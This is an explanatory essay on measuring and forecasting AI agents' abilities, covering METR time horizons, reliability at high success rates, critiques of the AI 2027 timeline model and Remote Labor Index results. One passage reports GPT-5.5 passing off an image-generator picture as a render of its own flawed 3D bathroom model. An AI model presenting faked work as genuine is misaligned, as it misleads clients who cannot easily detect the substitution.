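Because there are so few long tasks, the choice of tasks can change the results a lot. The January update raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%, mostly because the tasks had changed. Shortly before the update, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

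The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. A task can end up among the longest because someone overestimated it, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than METR's figures. That would make the best models' estimated horizons too long.

METR tried to estimate the effect of noise in the human times by adding more noise, measuring the change in horizons, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR also left out the public tasks. METR warns against putting much weight on these numbers because extrapolating beyond the data is very uncertain.

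The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. Under a logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail on very short tasks. The real Opus 4.6 fails on a few of them, which makes the fitted curve shallower and pushes the 50% point out to a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and brings the 50% point back in.

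Some choices instead bias the horizons downward. METR ignores failed human attempts, although a person giving up after ten hours is evidence that the task takes more than ten. Including these attempts would increase the estimated task lengths and so raise the horizons. However, METR's contractors were slower than top engineers at an AI company would be, which biases the horizons upward.

METR generally replies that the measure was never meant to be precise for a single model. The tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so misjudging how long a task takes a human by a factor of two or three has little effect on the trend over several years. This is a good defence of the long-run trend but a poor one of claims about the latest model or the last few months. Kwa partly concedes this, citing a colleague's point that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its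 estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong. Newer models make the problem worse because they do well on nearly every task in the suite. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

### Is length a measure of difficulty?

A 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong makes the more basic objection that hours aren't a common measure of difficulty, because tasks can be hard in different ways. They can require physical effort, calculation, persuasion or a new idea. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The essayist also can't see how to describe Isaac Newton's unusual productivity as a long time horizon. If the measure doesn't capture what makes some people so much better at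 science, it may not capture what AI needs to do science.

METR responds partly by defining a task as one coherent piece of work that can't easily be divided up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. The definition also excludes shovelling a canal across Mexico, another of the essayist's examples. But two coherent projects can still take equally long when only one of them needs a new idea, and this is the case that matters most for forecasting.

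METR largely concedes that point, calling human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for a model. Kwa cites SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours, and he says he still doesn't know why models don't succeed less often on them.

The essayist admits that a crude measure can still be useful for prediction, since a puzzle test like Raven's Matrices correlates with other abilities that look quite different. Within METR's suite, models succeed less often on longer tasks, and newer models manage longer ones. The essayist doubts that this pattern can be extended to inventing better machine-learning methods, which involves insights that no task in the suite requires.

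METR is also cautious about very long horizons. All its tasks are self-contained, but most months-long projects involve working with other people. Kwa writes that if a model had a three-year horizon, there would be no right answer as to whether it could do a person's job for three years alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

### From 50% to 99%

Marcus mainly objects to the 50% success rate. He says the central problem with generative AI is reliability, which a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate. Extrapolating from 50% to the success rates that many jobs require takes a model of how agents fail.

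Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of getting through a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. That would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. It would also suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes, since one failed step ruins the whole task.

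Solving the formula for t gives the longest task that an agent can do at success rate p:

t = T · log₂(1/p)

For 80% success this is 0.32 times T, and for 99% it is 0.0145 times T, or about one seventieth. An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 5.2 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the 0.32 his formula predicts, given the noise in the data. Opus 4.6 fits much worse. From its 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours, but METR's curve gives about 1 hour 10 minutes. Opus 4.6 fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than the formula predicts.

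Part of this mismatch comes from METR's choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, the ratio would be about 0.30, very close to Ord's. But Hamilton (2026) fitted a different curve, the Weibull, which adds one number to Ord's formula to let the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on:

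S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the same as Ord's formula. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result and withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate makes high reliability harder to reach. The table shows the longest task that an agent with a 16-hour horizon could do at each success rate, with Hamilton's lowest estimate for leading models in the last column.

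| Success rate | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5.2 h | 2.4 h |
| 90% | 2.4 h | 42 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 50 s |

The bottom row is calculated from a formula, and nobody has measured it. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. Marcus is therefore right that the data is missing at 99%. The 50% figure is also a poor guide to the 99% horizon, since the table's two reasonable formulas give estimates that differ by a factor of 17.

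### Do agents really fail less as a task goes on?

The average failure rate can fall over time even if agents don't settle into a task or learn to recover from mistakes. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 2 hours and the rest have one of 32 hours, with a constant failure rate in each. Average success falls to 80% at about 1 hour 20 minutes and to 50% at about 6 hours. The ratio of the first time to the second is 0.22, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. This happens because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, and the easy ones keep the average success rate up at longer lengths. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

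Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's can't rule it out, however many tasks METR adds. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because two runs will often give different results if most of an agent's failures are bad luck, whereas both will usually fail if the task is beyond the agent. Zhao calculates how far apart the curves for one success and for two successes in a row should be under each hypothesis, and applies this to METR's published runs.

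If Zhao's assumptions hold, the results for the five strongest models on the older suite are evidence against the failure rate falling as an agent works through a task. For the newer suite, the conclusion depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The assumption that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer can't be tested on this data. It is therefore unclear whether agents recover from mistakes better than Ord first thought. There is much stronger evidence that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty.

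That variation also affects the 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. METR's alternative curves, however, mostly raise the 80% horizon. Kwa says METR's 80% figure was something of an afterthought and the suite has too few tasks to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. Improving on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because it can make the curve shallower.

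People fail at long tasks too. In METR's original data, the human success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and a little above 20% on 12-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues that METR should compare models with people at each task length, because a fixed 80% success threshold may hold AI to a higher standard than professionals meet. METR puts little weight on its human success rates because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Employees would presumably do better, but few would finish 99% of two-day tasks as specified.

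### Twelve measures of reliability

Time horizons describe how often an agent succeeds, but users also need to know whether it will succeed again on the same request, or if the wording changes slightly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of reliability in 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, using ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering. The models worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

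The researchers ran each task five times and reworded its instructions in five ways. They also made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. They combined the results into 12 measures. For instance, if an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its runs of a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four in five succeed, and 0 if half do.

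Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most models still performed well when a tool broke, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, though, they weren't noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which is the information a reviewer would most want. Rule violations, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, were rarer in the newest models.

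This supports Marcus better than the 50% bar does, because it tracks reliability across generations of models. But Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. An agent that always fails at a task gets a perfect consistency score, while a better version that succeeds half the time gets zero. Their index can therefore improve slowly even while agents fail much less often. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark. Its newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it doesn't cover models released since the summer.

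### Retries, checking and review

Defenders of the graph reply that 50% success is already valuable if someone can pick out the good results. A reader commenting on Marcus's post argues that an agent that succeeds half the time is transformative for a researcher who checks its output and discards the failures, but a disaster if the output goes straight to a customer. Rabanser and colleagues similarly think that human review explains why coding assistants became so popular despite being unreliable, and that an agent with 90% success may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

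Retrying is the easiest remedy, but it helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, would produce at least one success 97% of the time. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the two-hour tasks, so more attempts could raise its success rate at that length from around half to about two-thirds at most. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who analysed all METR's runs and found that a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. The calculation for mathematical proofs in the last section is too optimistic for the same reason, because it also assumed independent attempts.

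Human review can save time even if retries don't help. Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and a reviewer needs two hours to tell whether it has. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average is 2 + 0.5 × 16 = 10 hours. The saving disappears if the review takes eight hours. With a two-hour review and 80% success, the average falls to 5.2 hours, so greater reliability still matters a lot when someone checks everything.

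The 80% horizon has also been rising. In METR's original data, it doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, Ord's original formula and a doubling time of seven months imply that the 99% horizon will reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. For jobs that need 99% reliability, that delay is long enough to turn a short timeline into a medium one. Marcus objects that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those horizons will keep rising.

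When a person reviews the work, the time spent checking it may matter more. Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to sort out. He says that to convert a horizon into time saved, METR would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking, for example by recording their screens.

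## Can a trend in scores be turned into a date?

If time horizons keep growing exponentially, turning them into a date takes one line of arithmetic. A horizon that is H₀ today and doubles every T months reaches a length H after

t = T · log₂(H / H₀)

months. METR's highest published reading is for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more for 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. The table shows how long it would take to get from there to a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). METR's data gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 89 days for the period since 2024. Four months is a value in between.

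| Target | Doublings needed | 89-day doubling | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month at 50% | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Working year at 50% | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Working month at 80% | 5.8 | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| Working year at 80% | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 65 months |

If we count from April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model, these dates range from February 2027 to September 2031. All of them depend on the growth staying exponential.

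The dates depend much more on the required success rate than on errors in the starting value. If Mythos Preview's true horizon is 8 or 32 hours rather than 16, the dates move by one doubling time, which is three to seven months. For a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success, the two formulas in the last section give a horizon of 14 minutes or 50 seconds at 99% success. With a four-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would then reach one working month in June 2029 or October 2030, compared with June 2027 for the 50% horizon.

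Forecasters have to use their own judgement to choose a row of the table, because the data don't show what length of software task, at what success rate, would mean that AI can take over a programmer's job. Two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* made very different choices. At 80% success, Nikola Jurkovic chose a horizon of 1.5 months and Eli Lifland chose 10 years. This 80-fold difference is 6.3 doublings, or about two years at a four-month doubling time.

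### The curve behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In about 45% of the simulations, growth was "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Most of the rest used ordinary exponential growth. The model then sped up every curve to account for AI's help with research.

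The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist, examined the model and its code. The forecasters had described the superexponential curve only in words, so titotal derived its equation. If each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the last, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T)^(−k), where k = −ln 2 / ln(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many such doublings take only T/α = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months and the formula gives no real numbers after that.

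The starting horizon H₀ doesn't appear in T/α, so a much weaker AI's horizon would become infinite on the same day. A Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the nanosecond test, but the date still depends on T and α, and neither is well known. The original model fixed α at 10%, with no uncertainty, and its range for T, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the infinite horizon anywhere from 25 to 90 months away.

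Lifland later tried to estimate α from his own coding experience. Comparing hour-long tasks with week-long ones suggested that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, while comparing week-long tasks with year-long ones suggested 30% less. The group chose a median of 8% for its next model, and by then it thought the current doubling time was 5.5 to 6 months. With those values, the horizon becomes infinite after about six years instead of less than four, not counting any help from AI.

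### Why expect the curve to bend upwards?

AI Futures Project gives two main reasons for expecting superexponential growth, and now thinks it should have given such growth more weight. METR's researchers had suggested the first. An AGI could do any task that people can do, however long, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. If AGI arrives, growth must therefore become superexponential at some point. But the argument assumes that AGI arrives, so we can't use it to predict when.

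The second reason is that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Once an AI has mastered these, going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks might be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks was. titotal doubts this, because language models learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for a week's work than for a year's. Another blogger, in *The practical value of flawed models*, also found the superexponential curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

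METR's tasks can't settle this disagreement yet. Lifland expects the bend in the trend to become substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months, but none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

### Six curves through the same points

In 2025 there were only 11 data points to fit. titotal drew two curves through them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, endorsing none of them, to show how much the forecast depends on the assumptions behind it. The table shows when each curve would reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder.

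| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, as in the whole data set | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
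| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Later measurements rule out some of these curves. The first two required an 80% horizon of about 250 working hours by mid-2026, but METR's best measurement was about three hours. Measurement error can't explain a gap that large.

The slow exponential has also matched the data poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes in April 2026. That is 3.6 doublings in about 13.5 months, or one every 3.7 months, although METR changed its task suite in between. A seven-month doubling time would have brought the horizon to only about an hour. The curve that continues the pace of 2024 and 2025 has matched the data best so far. However, three hours is still well below ten, so the data doesn't rule out the curve that levels off.

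### What the corrections did to the date

titotal also found a bug in how the model calculated AI's help with research. Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up the improvement of methods by only 3% to 30%. AI Futures Project says that fixing this bug alone would have moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

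Peter Johnson, another critic, found further problems, and the group paid him and titotal $500 each. With Lifland's settings, all the corrections together moved the horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters preferred their second, more complicated version, which titotal thought was worse in many ways. It began by estimating when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" these dates. The group accepts there were problems with how it combined the parts of this version.

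These mistakes show that the original model's dates deserved little trust, but not that a superhuman coder by 2027 was implausible, since the corrected model still gave it a 30% chance. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's own median was 2030 when the model's was December 2028, because he had allowed for mistakes he didn't know about. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo had also moved his median from 2027 to 2028 by the time titotal's critique appeared.

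The larger disagreement is about whether a model this uncertain is worth having. titotal had seen people base life decisions on it and recommends plans that would work whatever happens. Lifland replies that some decisions depend on when AGI will arrive, even if nobody states a date. Law school, for instance, costs a lot now and pays off over a career, so someone who enrols without thinking about AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away.

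*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, takes a position between these two. It advises governments to prepare for short timelines as one scenario among several, much as military planners prepare for wars they think unlikely. It also finds that nobody routinely carries out independent validation of influential forecasting models. In the case of *AI 2027*, almost a million people had visited the website within weeks, and a physicist working in his spare time found the bug.

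The coding-uplift method that AI Futures Project added in August 2026 doesn't require an assumption about how long a task the AI must be able to do. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2x, that the part above 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The part above 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

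This method is much less sensitive to the unknown threshold. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. But the starting value, today's uplift, now matters more, and people find it hard to measure. If it is really 1.2x, the date moves back by almost a year.

### The trillion-pound baby

Gary Marcus objects to extending these curves at all, and calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby who weighed 8 pounds at birth and kept doubling in weight every four months would weigh a trillion pounds soon after turning 12. In May 2026 he accused people of committing the fallacy by extending METR's graph indefinitely and by predicting that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030.

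He is right that exponential growth has to end, but his argument doesn't help predict when. The 50% horizon went from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to at least 16 hours three years later. Someone could have used the same argument before each of those eight doublings to predict that growth was about to stop, and been wrong each time. We know roughly when babies stop growing because we have seen so many grow up, but we have no such record for AI.

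The early part of a curve doesn't reveal where it will flatten either. A common model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and m is the time at which growth has got halfway to the ceiling. Long before m, this is almost the same as

y(t) ≈ (L · e^(−rm)) · e^(rt)

which is an ordinary exponential. Early data can only determine r and the product in brackets. A ceiling ten times higher, with a later midpoint, fits just as well. titotal ran into the same problem with RE-Bench, where an unrestricted fit put the ceiling barely above the scores AI already had. The *AI 2027* forecasters had assumed a ceiling a third above the best human's score instead.

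A short timeline requires the trend to continue for only three to ten more doublings, according to the table at the start of this section. To challenge a short timeline by arguing that the trend will end, a critic needs a reason to expect it to end before then. Marcus mentions shortages of energy and chips, limits to training aimed at benchmarks, and problems such as hallucination that current methods may never solve, but he doesn't estimate when any of these would take effect.

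### What could end the trend early?

The clearest reasons concern the resources behind the trend. In the AI Futures Project's model, the horizon depends on effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. If each doubling of the horizon needs the same multiple of effective compute, halving the exponential growth rate of effective compute would lengthen a four-month doubling time to eight months. Reaching a horizon of one working month at 50% success would then take 27 months instead of 14.

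Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning will become a much more expensive way to improve models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so every token gives it something to learn from. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and learns from the results. If the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, an attempt thousands of tokens long yields at most one bit of information.

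Companies could tolerate this inefficiency while reinforcement learning used little of their computing power. If it uses 1% of the compute for training a model, using ten times as much raises the total by 9%. Once it uses half, using ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. Gains that at first needed little extra compute would then need far more. Ord's argument is a good reason to expect slower gains from reinforcement learning, but a weaker guide to overall progress. Developers may find ways to get more feedback from each attempt, and one bit about a hard problem may teach a model more than many bits about ordinary text.

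Revenue growth has a more definite limit. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to AI Futures Project. At that rate, a company with $50 billion in revenue would reach $50 trillion in three years, a large share of world output, so growth has to slow soon. The AI Futures Project already assumes a slowdown, and its median estimate of current growth is five- to sevenfold a year. But investors can pay for new computing power before the revenue arrives, so slower revenue growth needn't slow AI progress immediately.

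The supply of chips and electricity is harder to expand quickly, because factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. The original *AI 2027* code included a slowdown in progress after 2029. More recently, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project wrote that he expected more capital spending by the industry than he had in December 2025. Lifland worries more about a shortage of good training data, and adds some time to his forecast to account for it. These constraints are reasons to expect a slowdown eventually, but they give little reason to expect one in 2027.

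### Has progress slowed so far?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best public evidence against a slowdown. Its rise sped up in mid-2024, and in August 2026 AI Futures Project still put it at 15 points a year. A linear rise in the index is consistent with an exponential rise in time horizons. In the group's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of index points and, on an exponential trend, multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor.

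Marcus uses the index to argue that Mythos Preview was no great leap, citing a chart by Ramez Naam in which the model is not far off the trend. The chart is a fair reply to people who thought progress had suddenly become much faster, but it is also evidence that progress hadn't slowed.

The acceleration in 2024 is less certain than the continued rise. It came at about the time reasoning models appeared, when researchers were also releasing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. If the new benchmarks separate models more sharply than the old ones did, the index would climb faster even if ability grew at the same rate. METR's suite has a similar changeover from very short tasks to longer ones, so the two measures could show the same acceleration partly because they share a flaw.

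The index also has no score that corresponds to AGI. It can help show whether progress is slowing, but to get a date from it, a forecaster has to choose a threshold or link the index to something else, such as revenue.

### How much data is behind the forecasts?

Forecasts that link computing power to ability need data on both for the same models. For the single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa (2026) collected public data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

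Compute estimates and METR horizons are mostly available for different models. Companies rarely disclose the compute behind their closed models, and Costa had no estimate for 19 of the 27 in his sample, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight models had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. A forecaster who wants to know how much more compute another doubling of the horizon will take must therefore rely on the seven older systems with both figures or make assumptions about the rest. This is a problem for forecasting models like the AI Futures Project's, but less of one for someone who plots horizons against release dates.

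Costa also found that 52 of his 71 quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all of them. He doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its limitations made much of the audit possible. Costa selected the sample himself, and a different selection could change the percentages. AI companies have private data that could fill some of the gaps.

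Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new task suites, and found that each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that is right, a seven-month doubling time on the old suite becomes 5.8 months on the new one without any change in the models. Seven models are too few to settle the size of the effect. But when Kokotajlo brought his Automated Coder date forward in April 2026, AI Futures Project listed the switch to the new suite among the reasons.

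## How much paid work can AI agents complete?

Time horizons and capability indices are indirect evidence about whether AI can do a job. A more direct test is to give an agent work that a professional has already done for money and ask whether a client would accept the agent's version. The best-known such test is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025.

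### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the finished work. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animated videos, data analysis and small games. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000, which raises the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

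The agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people then compare this version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority finds the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. All but 10 of the projects are private, so contamination is much less of a worry than with SWE-bench.

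The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. Agents did best on sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. Of the work they submitted, about 46% was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files (some had more than one fault). In one case, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Better software around the model could probably prevent many of the corrupted files, but it wouldn't do much to improve childlike drawings.

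Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judging was reliable, because nearly all the work failed, and two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of it would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every piece of work marked as a success, which is a better safeguard.

### From 6 projects to 38

The table lists each new highest score, plus the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which the researchers tested in the same round as Fable 5. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

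| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with Anthropic's Cowork harness | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

The first figure published for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* on 6 July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that it covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the test was finished. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The 15.8% in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* matches 38 successes out of 240, so the researchers probably tested the rest after the government lifted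 its restrictions. In late July, Fable 5 was still the newest model on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

If we treat the projects as a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval is about 1% to 5% for Manus and 12% to 21% for Fable 5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. The size of the rise is less certain because Manus completed only six projects. If it had completed eight, Fable 5's score would be less than five times as high.

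The test conditions also changed. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. In July, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had $50 and Fable 5 had $150. Each could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says this improved results, but it didn't publish scores for an older model under the new conditions, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the models.

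The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner. Both ran in Claude Code with the same kind of reviewer, and Fable 5 got a larger budget mainly because its tokens cost more. Fable 5 still scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, so better models account for at least a good part of the increase.

If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each of its 38 successes would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price. The true cost was lower, since the researchers set the budget high enough for most projects to finish within it. But a client would also have to pay someone to separate the 38 good results from the 202 bad ones.

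### A faked bathroom and a lenient judge

In one project, a client with a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of a property asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layout options, and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would build a 3D model of the room and render the pictures from it. GPT-5.5 built a model, but it was misshapen and had no surface textures, so the attractive picture it submitted came from an image generator instead. The fake is hard to spot without opening the 3D file, and a client who missed it might only find out when a builder tried to use the design.

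This kind of failure matters a lot for anyone who wants to replace the human judges with AI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project in the relevant applications. It set the judge's threshold using four older agents, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time, and then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
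|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

With other reasonable thresholds, the overestimates were roughly 3 and 2.5 times. The researchers say this happens because a judge needs to operate professional software well, which is what current agents are worst at. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can still help to compare them.

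An error that grows with newer models is especially misleading for forecasters because it looks like faster progress. Between the older agents and Opus 4.8, the acceptance rate rose more than fivefold when the AI judge assessed the work, but only about two and a half times when people did.

### Long projects weren't harder

METR's time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects take professionals longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons. Current agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

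There were at most 38 successes across all project lengths, so a slight decline in success rate on longer projects could easily go unnoticed. But a strong relationship like the one in METR's software tasks should have shown up. Its absence is a good reason not to apply METR's trend to remote work in general, even if the trend holds for programming.

### Why are GDPval scores so much higher?

Results were very different on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI released at about the same time. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, human raters preferred the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, to the professional's in 47% of cases. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5% at the time.

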